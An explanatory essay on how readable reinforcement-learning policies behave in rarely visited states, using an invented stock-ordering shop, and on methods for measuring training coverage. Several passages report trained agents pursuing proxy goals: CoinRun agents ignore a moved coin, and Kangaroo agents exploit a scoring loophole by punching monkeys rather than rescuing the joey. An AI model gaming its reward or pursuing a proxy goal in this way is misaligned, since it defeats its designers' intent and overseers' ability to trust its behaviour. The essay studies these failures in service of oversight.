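# Reading explanations of a learned policy in states it rarely visited

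## Learned policies, the states they visit, and how they are explained

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A thermostat follows a policy that an engineer wrote. A learned policy comes from training, most often reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts the rule to raise the score. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to robots, dialogue systems, energy management and self-driving cars. Most of the resulting policies are neural networks, whose thousands or millions of parameters interact in ways nobody can follow by inspection.

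Some researchers therefore build policies in a form that people can read, such as a sum of curves or a short decision tree. This form covers every possible situation, including those that training rarely produced. An overseer, meaning the person or body responsible for approving, monitoring or stopping a policy, may care most about those rare situations. How useful it is to read the policy there depends on how training shaped it, which depends on the situations it encountered while learning.

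### A shop that orders its own stock

An invented shop sells one product, about 20 units a day, and has room for 100. At closing time each day, a policy sets the size of that day's order. Goods arrive on the second morning after the order, so yesterday's order has not yet arrived when the policy sets today's.

The *state* is the information the policy acts on, here the stock on hand and yesterday's order. The *action* is the number of units to order today. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, here the day's takings minus the cost of goods and storage. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as sixty trading days in a simulator, which then resets the shop. The policy maps each state either to a single action or to probabilities over actions. It usually gives probabilities during training, because some randomness lets it try orders it would otherwise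 never place.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms. The program runs one episode with the current policy and records every state, action and reward. For each day, it computes the *return* by adding up the rewards from that day onward, usually multiplying each later reward by one more factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. It then changes the policy's parameters to make the recorded action more probable in the recorded state, in proportion to the return. A common refinement first subtracts the state's usual return, so that an order that did worse than usual becomes less probable. The program then runs another episode. The update includes terms only for states that occurred, so if the shop never held 90 units during the episode, no term concerns 90 units.

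### Where a policy goes

The *visitation distribution* describes how often each state occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment. For the shop it is roughly the share of evenings that end with each combination of stock and yesterday's order. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the standard discounted version:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + … ]

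Here Pr(s₁ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state *s* after one step, and so on for later steps. The formula adds up the chances of being in the state at each step, counts later steps for less, and scales the result so that the values for all states sum to 1. With γ at 0.99, a visit after sixty steps counts a little over half as much as a visit at the start. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aptly describes the quantity as a slightly warped visit count. According to *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019), programmers commonly use the collected samples in the update without the discounted weighting, so many training runs use something close to a plain tally of visits.

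The distribution enters the mathematics of training directly. In the simplest case the policy is a table with one adjustable probability for each pair of state and action. Agarwal and colleagues give the rate at which the expected return changes with the probability of action *a* in state *s*:

d(s) × Q(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking *a* in *s* and following the policy afterwards. The first factor, how often the policy visits *s*, is the one that matters here. Suppose the shop spends one evening in 200 with 20 units in stock and 20 on the way, and one evening in 100,000 with 90 in stock and 20 on the way. For orders of equal value, training pushes the policy 500 times less strongly in the second state. In a state the policy never visits, the push is zero, even if its action there would be disastrous.

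This weakening occurs with plain gradient steps, and some algorithms remove it by rescaling the steps. Agarwal and colleagues prove that one of these algorithms, the natural policy gradient, converges at a speed that does not depend on how well the starting states cover the rest, but their proof assumes exact gradients. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) similarly says that the result for the closely related trust-region methods holds when learning involves no approximation or estimation error. A real training run estimates its gradients from visits, and three visits to a state give a poor estimate however the steps are rescaled.

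According to the same work, a stochastic policy has a non-zero chance of visiting every state it can reach, so in principle it could still visit a rare state. But a state with a one-in-a-billion chance per step will most likely not appear in a run of ten million steps.

The policy's output at 90 units depends on how the policy is represented. In a table, an entry that training never updated keeps its starting value. In a curve, tree or neural network, one parameter affects the output at many states, so an update that improves the order at 30 units can also change the order at 90, in a direction that depends on the shape of the function. The policy then gives a definite output at a state where its *training support*, the degree to which visited data and rewards determined that output, is close to zero.

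### Why good policies avoid the states that matter to an overseer

Training may visit dangerous states often at first, but it visits them less as the policy learns to avoid their large penalties. The shop's early orders are nearly random, and on a few evenings the shelves overflow. As the policy gets better at avoiding gluts, its closing stock settles between about 5 and 35 units, and training stops producing data about overflowing shelves.

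Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that the effect can undo what a program has already learned. They studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that choose actions by estimating the return of each one. When a learned policy stops visiting certain states, those states make up less and less of the training data, and the network's estimates for them drift. Large negative rewards did not prevent this, because once the catastrophic episodes had dropped out of the stored experience, the updates no longer discouraged a return to them. On a toy problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions, the network kept revisiting catastrophes as long as it kept learning. They note that a table, which stores a separate estimate for each state and action, does not forget in this way, which suggests that shared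 parameters cause the forgetting.

Their remedy was to train a second network to predict whether a catastrophe is near, drawing half of each training batch from a permanent store of dangerous states. The network's prediction, multiplied by a penalty factor λ, lowers the value of entering such states. If an optimal policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, and the second network is accurate, the penalty reduces average return by at most λε, so the loss is small when those visits are rare. The scheme requires someone to name the catastrophes in advance, and some of them have to happen.

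Designers can also widen the range of states visited in training by starting episodes in unusual states. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023) randomized the opening stock levels of a simulated supply chain around their defaults, and found this important for learning a sensible policy at all. This method helps with states that a designer thinks of, but it helps less with odd combinations of features that nobody listed. Counting how often training reached those combinations is a separate problem.

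### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Siems and colleagues take their terms from a 2021 survey by Claire Glanois and co-authors. In that survey, *interpretability* is a property of a model's architecture that lets people understand its decisions by looking at the model. *Explainability* is a process that tries to justify a prediction after the model has made it. Saulières (2026) makes the same distinction with the words "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, but notes that the field has not agreed on how to classify its methods.

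The distinction matters because an explanation added afterwards is separate from the policy and can disagree with it. It might be a simpler copy of the policy, or a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to one decision. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes such methods, in the setting of language models, for relying on auxiliary approximations and not on the model's own computation. When a policy is interpretable by design, the explanation is the policy itself, so if the plotted rule gives an order of 8 units at some stock level, the policy orders 8 units there.

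A decision tree can be the policy itself or an imitation of another kind of policy, and the two can look identical, so a person who receives a tree should ask which it is. Saulières counts 10 works that do the first and 17 that do the second. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, warn that a tree fitted afterwards can perform arbitrarily worse than the policy it approximates, and they offer a training method whose result is exactly equivalent to a tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also avoids the copying step, by training the tree itself with policy gradients.

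*TREX* (2026) distinguishes global explanations, which describe a policy's overall behaviour, from local ones, which explain a single decision. A readable policy can serve as both. Much of its appeal is that it is global, which is also why it covers states the policy hardly ever visited.

Nearly all of this work concerns small controllers. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) points out that research on explaining reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with lightweight agents on conventional decision tasks and has largely neglected language models trained with reinforcement learning. Topin and colleagues claim readability only for trees small enough for a person to hold in mind all at once.

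### Two readable policies for the shop

Shops had readable ordering rules long before machine learning. Under the classic base-stock policy, the manager reorders whenever stock drops below a fixed threshold. Siems and colleagues wanted a rule that a manager could inspect as easily but that would respond to changing conditions, and they used an *additive model*, whose output is a sum of functions of single features:

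output = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N)

β is a constant. Each *shape function* f turns one feature into a contribution, and a reader can draw it as a curve. In their *neural additive model* each shape function is a small neural network with a single input. The curves describe the contributions exactly, because the model does nothing with the features except add those contributions up. The price is that the effect of stock on the sum cannot depend on yesterday's order.

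A *tree policy* instead chooses an action by applying threshold tests to state features, as *SPOT* (2025) describes. Each internal node compares one feature with a cut-off value and sends the state down one of two branches, until the state reaches a leaf that holds an action.

Here are both for the shop, with made-up numbers. The additive policy starts from 20 units. Its stock curve falls in a straight line from +20 at an empty shelf, through 0 at 20 units, to −15 at 35 units, then curves slowly upward to −12 at 90 units. Its curve for yesterday's order falls from +20 at no order, through 0 at an order of 20, to −20 at an order of 40.

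| | Additive policy | Tree policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for today's order | 20 + stock curve + yesterday's-order curve | Stock at most 15: order 35 if yesterday's order was at most 20, otherwise order 20. Stock from 16 to 28: order 20. Stock above 28: order 5. |
| Stock 10, yesterday's order 30 | 20 + 10 − 10 = 20 | 20 |
| Stock 20, yesterday's order 20 | 20 + 0 + 0 = 20 | 20 |
| Stock 35, yesterday's order 20 | 20 − 15 + 0 = 5 | 5 |
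| Stock 90, yesterday's order 20 | 20 − 12 + 0 = 8 | 5 |

The first three lines make commercial sense and describe the kinds of evening the shop had many times. The orders in the last line are odd. The shelf already holds 90 units, more than four days' sales, yet the additive policy orders 8, more than it would order with 35 on the shelf. The tree orders 5 because 90 units falls in the same leaf as 30.

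An older kind of readable policy, a table of learned values, might have hinted at which states the agent never visited. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives as its simple example a table with one value for each action in each state, which a user can look up directly. If the table started at zero, the row for 90 units may still hold zeros, and an attentive reader will suspect that the agent was never in that state. A curve extends to the edge of the plot and looks the same whether it is based on thousands of evenings or none, unless someone marks the difference, as Siems and colleagues do by shading each plot according to how often the agent met each value.

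Suppose a supplier's mistake leaves the shop with 90 units tonight. The manager finds 90 on the stock plot and reads off −12. What has the manager learned about a stock level that the shop almost never had?

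## What an explanation can be right or wrong about

The manager who reads −12 off the stock curve can work out that the policy will order 8 units tonight, and that is correct. Whether 8 is a sensible order is a different matter, and so is whether training had much to do with it. Anyone reading an explanation at a state *s* may be after one of four things:

1. Output: which action does the policy give at *s*?
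2. Support: did visited data and rewards determine that action?
3. Quality: is the action good?
4. Reason: does the reason the reader has inferred for the policy's behaviour still hold at *s*?

On an ordinary evening, with 20 units on the shelf and 20 on the way, all four answers are reassuring. The policy orders 20, training produced many such evenings, and 20 units replace a day's sales. The manager reads the curve as showing that more stock leads to a smaller order because the stock covers tomorrow's customers, and this fits what happens. With 90 units on the shelf, only the policy's output is clear. Training produced almost no such evenings. The order is poor because the 20 units ordered yesterday will arrive at a shelf with room for 10, and the shop will still close tomorrow with about 80 units. The manager's reason also fails, because the curve rises beyond 35 units, where more stock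 leads to a larger order.

A policy can also have plenty of training data behind a bad action. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the Atari game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay there and punch. They visited those states constantly during training and were rewarded for what they did in them. An action can also be good by luck. If the shop's stock curve had continued in a straight line past 35 units, it would have reached −70 at 90 units, the total would have been −50, and the program would have placed no order. That would have been the right decision, but with no more data behind it than the order of 8.

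### The argument from exactness

Readable policies invite an argument that runs like this:

1. The readable form is the policy.
2. The policy has an output at every state.
3. So the explanation is exact at every state.
4. So a reader can trust the explanation at every state.

Some researchers claim that explanations of certain models are faithful to how those models work. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, call the plotted curves an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) claims that training a tree policy directly guarantees that the explanation exactly matches the learned policy. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, write that in such models "the reasoning is always faithful". An overseer worried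 about rare states would also like to conclude that the policy can be trusted in them.

The explanation and the policy are identical in the function the computer runs, but often not in the version the reader sees. Rounding a cut-off in a decision tree can send a state down the wrong branch, and a plot may leave out some states. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) plotted the future states that trained agents expected to reach. For an agent balancing a pole on a cart, they showed only states with the cart near the middle, because it rarely drifts to the extremes. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it omits the region an overseer of rare events would want to see. An explanation can also be faithful but partial. Suppose a lender's rule refuses everyone with income below $5,000. Under the definition that Zhong and colleagues use, "income below $5,000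 and age at most 20" counts as a faithful explanation of one refusal, although the rule also refuses older applicants with incomes below $5,000.

There can be other gaps between the plot and the action. If the shop's program caps the stock reading at 40 before passing it to the curve, the policy treats 90 units as 40, and the part of the plot above 40 is never used. If the policy chooses at random among orders, the curves give the probability of each order but don't determine tonight's. A reader could check those probabilities against many evenings in a common state, but would have only one order to check in a state that occurs once in ten years. The readable part of a policy may also depend on an unreadable one. The trees that Delfosse and colleagues built test quantities such as the distance between two objects, which a separate program extracts from the game. A reader can see from the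 tree what follows from the extracted distance, but not whether the extraction works on an unusual screen.

These objections are valid, but the developer can address them by publishing the stored numbers, the full range, and every step from the sensor to the action.

The kinds of model discussed here have an output in every state. A tree has a leaf for any combination of numbers, and a small network returns a value for any number. This is true even before training. An untrained neural additive policy has random parameters, yet its curves cover every stock level and describe the policy exactly. Nobody would use that policy to run a shop, so the exactness of an explanation cannot be what makes a policy's action trustworthy.

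Once the developer has made the repairs, the explanation is exact everywhere, so a reader can trust it to give the output at 90 units as much as at 20. The argument goes wrong by extending that trust to the other three questions, which exactness doesn't settle. Judging support requires a record of what training visited, and judging quality requires some knowledge of what the action will lead to. A reason has to be checked against both the function and the world.

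### What the case for readable models claims

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the strongest case for using readable models. Part of the argument is that a separate explanation of a black box cannot match it everywhere, because it would then be an equivalent model and the black box would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten. This is a serious worry for rare states, which could all fall within that tenth, and using a readable model removes it.

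Rudin also argues that readable models are often nearly as accurate as less readable ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements and exposed false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Rudin explains why accurate readable models should exist by using the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that fit a dataset about equally well. Finite data usually allow many such models, which make different predictions. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a readable one.

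All this concerns what the model computes. Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. Discussing medical systems, she also warns that a database may not represent every situation that can arise, so a model may end up making predictions for cases very different from those it was trained on. This can happen with a readable model too.

The Rashomon argument raises a problem here, because if many models fit the data equally well, the data cannot show which is right where they differ. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data or algorithm may produce a completely different model, and suggests this gives experts more freedom to choose one they find interpretable. Two equally accurate additive models may disagree about what the shop should order at 90 units, and an expert who chose between them would in effect be setting the order by hand. That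 might well be an improvement, but the order would then rest on the expert's judgement and not on training.

### True to the model or true to the data

A dispute about feature attributions involves a similar distinction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the *Shapley value*, a score that averages how much the output changes when a feature's value becomes known. To calculate it, the features not yet known must be given values. The interventional version chooses these values independently of the known features, while the observational version uses values that usually accompany them.

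For a linear model, the interventional score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so a feature the model does not use scores zero. The observational version can give such a feature a nonzero score. When Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, body mass index still received a score because it correlates with features the model did use. They call the interventional version true to the model and the observational one true to the data, and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. On a set of loans, they reset each applicant's features to the average in order of score, and the predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. On gene data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. *Statistical and Structural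 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

The curves of a readable policy are true to the model, so the manager can use them to predict tonight's order. It would be a mistake to treat them as true to the data and read the rise beyond 35 units as a fact about full shelves learned in training. The observational version would not help either, because it has to estimate what usually accompanies a stock of 90, and there are hardly any such evenings in the data.

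### Two policies that training cannot tell apart

Suppose that a second policy matches the shop's additive policy except that its stock curve keeps falling in a straight line past 35 units, and that training with either policy never takes the shop above 35. Both policies start from the same states and give the same orders there, so the next day's states have the same probabilities, as do the states on every later day. The policies therefore have the same visitation distribution and expected return, and no score from training can distinguish them, however long training runs. Yet at 90 units, one orders 8 and the other orders nothing. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

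A few unusual states in training may not be enough to favour the intended goal over a *proxy*, another goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. If the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training situations, a policy that always follows the proxy can lose at most α in average return. The paper proves that when α is no larger than the shortfall training tolerates, some policy passes as near-optimal in training and still pursues the proxy after deployment. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, but the differences in return are small enough to miss. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes around 80,000 episodes of each policy to detect a gap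 of 0.001 in their averages.

In their experiments, the effect appeared even when the share of unusual training mazes was far from tiny. In one task, a mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the threshold was about 1%.

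### The agents that kept going right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was trained on, and so earns little reward. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents were neural networks that received only the screen image as input, and they trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps.

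The researchers then put the coin in random accessible places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves.

Scores alone don't show this failure clearly, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The standard agent could have done slightly better just by avoiding monsters and lava more often. The definition of the failure is also incomplete. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low a reward has to be, and 59% looks low only when compared with the baseline.

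The agents could have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", since both fit the training levels. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies, though they were trained together on the same levels.

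Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough. The amount of variety needed evidently differs between tasks, since the cheese maze took 10%.

Behaviour that training leaves open can still follow a regular pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them unfamiliar pairs of objects in 276 maze environments. Training had not constrained these choices, yet a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Colour mattered more in a maze test by Langosco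 and colleagues, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Such patterns are therefore hard to guess from general principles.

### When reading separates policies and watching does not

Nobody could have found the CoinRun agent's flaw by reading its policy, because the policy was a large network working from pixels. In a decision tree over named features, moving the coin cannot change the action if no test involves the coin, directly or through another feature. A reader can see this from the tree before anyone builds a test level.

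*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* reports a case of this kind in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree policy solved the task every time, but the tests in the tree showed that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. Unreadable policies also got stuck, but without any such warning beforehand. The researchers retrained the tree with random positions, and it then solved the varied versions. The grid world's designers had built it to test for misgeneralization, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for.

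The Pong result from Delfosse and colleagues is more impressive because they did not expect it. Their readable agent, a tree distilled from a neural policy, chose its moves mostly from the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Watching ordinary games would hardly have revealed this habit, because the opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. Maps of which pixels mattered to ordinary deep agents had also looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. Strictly, the tree was evidence only about the distilled copy, so a further test was needed to confirm the problem. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

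Reading the shop's two policies can distinguish them, which watching training never can, provided the reader looks at the curve beyond 35 units and the program really uses that curve. Watching can also distinguish them if someone first fills the shelf to 90, much as the researchers moved the coin, but someone has to think of that test. A reader only has to look at the policy, at least while it is small enough to read. Neither method shows which policy is better until someone works out what happens to the stock.

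Reading the curve helps less with reasons. The manager's reason had two parts, a dependence (more stock, smaller order) and a purpose (the stock will cover tomorrow's sales). The curve shows the dependence and where it breaks down, but not the purpose. Yau and colleagues prove a related limit for agents that learn a value for each action. When several policies are optimal, nobody can reliably recover the expected outcome from the learned values afterwards. In their example, two actions lead by different routes to the same total reward, so both have a value of 2, and nobody can tell from that value which route the agent expects to take.

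Their remedy is to record the future states behind each value during training. Each time the program updates a value, it also updates a tally of those states. If the values and tallies are stored in tables that start at zero, multiplying a tally by the rewards gives exactly the original value. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, but the method still worked well in their experiments.

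## How to tell that a state was rarely visited

Suppose the shop's simulator saved the stock and yesterday's order for every evening of training. An overseer could then look up how often tonight's state occurred. Counting works when states repeat, as they do if there are a few thousand combinations of stock and order and training covers millions of evenings. If a feature is continuous, such as temperature, almost every exact state occurs once or never, so the overseer has to measure how much data lies near the state instead. There are several ways to do this, and each can miss a gap in the data.

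| Measure | What it gives for a state | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Number of visits to the state or to its bin | Wide bins hide gaps inside them, and narrow bins are nearly all empty |
| Density | Visits per unit of volume around the state | Needs an estimate, which gets worse as features are added |
| Membership of the support | Whether the state has any chance of occurring | How small the chance is |
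| Feature range | Whether each feature lies between its lowest and highest recorded value | Gaps within the range, and unusual combinations |
| Convex hull | Whether the state lies in the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every visit | Empty areas inside that region |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the closest visit | Whether that visit was a one-off; the answer also changes with the units of each feature |

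A policy that randomizes its actions has some chance of visiting almost every reachable state, so checking whether that chance is above zero is of little practical use. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a threshold instead. They call a state on-policy if the agent encounters it with a probability above some small α, off-policy if only other policies do, and unreachable if no policy does. Unreachable states can look ordinary. In the Atari game Amidar, where a player earns points by tracing the lines of a grid, they filled in one line segment before the game started. The trained agent then earned about a tenth of its usual reward, although it had less of the grid left to trace.

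### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

A range check is enough to flag the evening with 90 units, because the shop's stock rarely went above 35. But some states pass a range check and are just as new. Up to 35 units, both curves of the shop's additive policy are straight lines, so it simplifies to "order 60, minus the stock, minus yesterday's order". By the next evening, yesterday's order has arrived and a day's sales have left, so the new stock and the order just placed always add up to 60 minus that day's sales. If sales run between 13 and 27 a day, the stock varies from 6 to 34 and the previous order from 13 to 27, but their sum stays between 33 and 47. An evening with 32 units in stock and 26 on the way has both values in their usual ranges, but they add up to 58, which under this policy could only follow a day with two sales. Because the policy created this pattern, a manager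 who overrides one order can break it.

*Marginal coverage*, which counts visits for each feature alone, cannot reveal a lack of *joint coverage*, which counts visits for combinations of features. In an extreme case, two features have ten bins each, and 1,000 visits are spread evenly along the diagonal of the 100 combinations, so that the lowest bin of one feature always occurs with the lowest bin of the other, and so on up. Each of the 20 single-feature bins holds 100 visits, but 90 of the 100 combinations are empty. Visits spread evenly over all 100 combinations would give the same 20 counts. With a third feature on the same diagonal, 990 of the 1,000 combinations would be empty.

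A model still gives outputs for combinations of feature values that are missing from its training data. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) simulated 1,000 observations in which two features were never both positive, and fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees. In the region with no data, where both features were positive, the predictions rose roughly with the square of the first feature.

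Ecologists have the same problem when they use a model of where a species lives to predict where it could live under other conditions. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) note that most checks look at each variable's range individually, and they offer a tool that also detects new combinations of values. The tool produces two scores, according to the documentation of GRASS, a mapping program. One adds up how far each variable lies outside its range. The other uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from the average, adjusted for the spread of the data and correlations between variables.

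This example assumes that the shop's daily sales average 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and do not depend on the previous day's. An evening with 32 items on the shelf and 26 on the way is as far from the average evening, in plain units, as one with 8 on the shelf and 26 on the way. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.7 and the second only 2.1, because low stock usually goes with a large previous order. Mahalanobis distance assumes that the data form a single cloud. If the visited states formed a ring, the empty centre would have a distance of zero and so would look like the most familiar state.

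The overseer also has to choose a cut-off. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, review a rule that sets it at the most extreme point in the data, so a single unusual visit can widen the boundary. In their study of more than 7,000 lakes, they recommend comparing several cut-offs.

### The dispute over convex hulls

A convex hull works well when the visits lie exactly on the diagonal, because the hull is then just that line and every other combination counts as outside. It works less well when the visits follow a bent line. Suppose the designers add training runs that start with 100 units on the shelf and place no orders until the stock falls below 35. The record now includes evenings with 80 or 60 units on the shelf and nothing on the way. A state with 60 on the shelf and 10 on the way lies inside the hull, although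 no recorded evening had both more than 35 units on the shelf and an order on the way.

With many features, the convex hull has the opposite fault and excludes nearly every new point. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. The paper cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of *N* earlier ones tends to 1 if *N* is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is below. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

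They found the same decline in real data. After projecting a million training photographs from the ImageNet collection into 10 dimensions, they found 81% of the test photographs inside the hull. The share was 48% in 20 dimensions and 22% in 30. When they used features from a trained network instead, the share fell from 90% in 10 dimensions to 1% in 30. They concluded that being outside the hull does not indicate that a model will fail, since networks classify such photographs well.

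Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had tested the wrong space. A network's internal activity may consist of 128 numbers but vary in only a few independent ways. If the activity follows a curve through the larger space, a point halfway along the curve can lie off the straight line between its ends, and so outside their hull. To find the underlying dimensions, he trained a second network to compress the activity and reconstruct it. Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy on two standard image sets, and almost all test images then lay inside the hull.

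That share depends on how much one compresses the data, and with 16 dimensions it was only about half. In those 16-dimensional cases, distance to the nearest training image generally predicted errors better than hull membership did. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while those just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether networks interpolate, but neither supports using the hull to decide whether to trust an output.

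The choice of coordinates matters for policies too. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) trained agents to reach a goal in a small walled grid and tested them with goals in new places, so every test state was unreachable in training. With 16 training layouts and a fixed map, agents trained with REINFORCE completed 28% of the test games. When Charniak redrew the map with the agent always at the centre, they completed 90%. A wall to the agent's left now looked the same wherever the agent stood, so states that were new on the fixed map had familiar parts on the centred one. An overseer should therefore measure coverage in the features the policy uses.

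### Letting a tree find the empty regions

Another approach turns the search for gaps into a sorting task. Hooker (2004), in *Diagnosing extrapolation*, proposed it, and Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call it *Monte Carlo extrapolation classification*. It has four steps:

1. Label every recorded visit "data".
2. Scatter random points evenly over the box that the feature ranges span, and label them "background".
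3. Train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to tell the two labels apart.
4. For any state, read off the estimated probability that it is background.

With equal numbers of both kinds, this probability estimates

R(x) = U(x) / (U(x) + P(x))

where U is the density of the background and P the density of the visits. A score above 0.5 means that the state resembles the background more than the data. In the diagonal example, 1,000 background points put about 10 in each of the 100 combinations. A combination on the diagonal scores 10/(10 + 100), or 0.09, and an empty one scores 1. A tree also divides the whole space into boxes that a person can read, each with its own score.

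The score depends on the size of the box from which the background points are drawn. A combination with 5 visits and 10 background points scores 10/15, or 0.67. Doubling the range of both features spreads the same 1,000 background points over four times the area, so on average only 2.5 of them fall in that combination and its score drops to 2.5/7.5, or 0.33. The state is then classed as well covered instead of sparse, although its number of visits hasn't changed.

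The diagonal is also difficult for the tree. Programs usually grow a tree by choosing the split that best separates the labels at each step. Here no first split helps, because any cut on one feature leaves the same ratio of visits to background on both sides. A program that stops when no split helps would give the whole square a score of 0.5. If a program instead cuts at the midpoint, one more cut in each half removes half the background without losing a visit.

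In high dimensions, the random points leave most of the space empty and the classifier does poorly. Scholbeck and colleagues describe Hooker's remedy, which replaces the random points in each box with the number expected from the box's volume. This removes the noise from random sampling, but the visited states remain as sparse as before.

### Whose visits count

All these measures need a list of visits, and at least three lists could be used for a policy: visits during training, visits by the final policy, and visits after deployment. In the shop example, overflowing shelves are mostly on the first list, and suppliers' mistakes that the simulator left out are only on the third.

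Counting all training visits to a state can overstate how much they shaped the final policy there, because later updates may have overwritten what the policy learned from early visits. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a deep Q-network's preferred action changes during training on Atari games. A single update changed it in about 10% of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners they surveyed was that this much change would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the rate was still about 5% per update. The rate dropped sharply when they let only a linear model keep learning, so a simple readable policy may retain more from its early visits than a deep network does.

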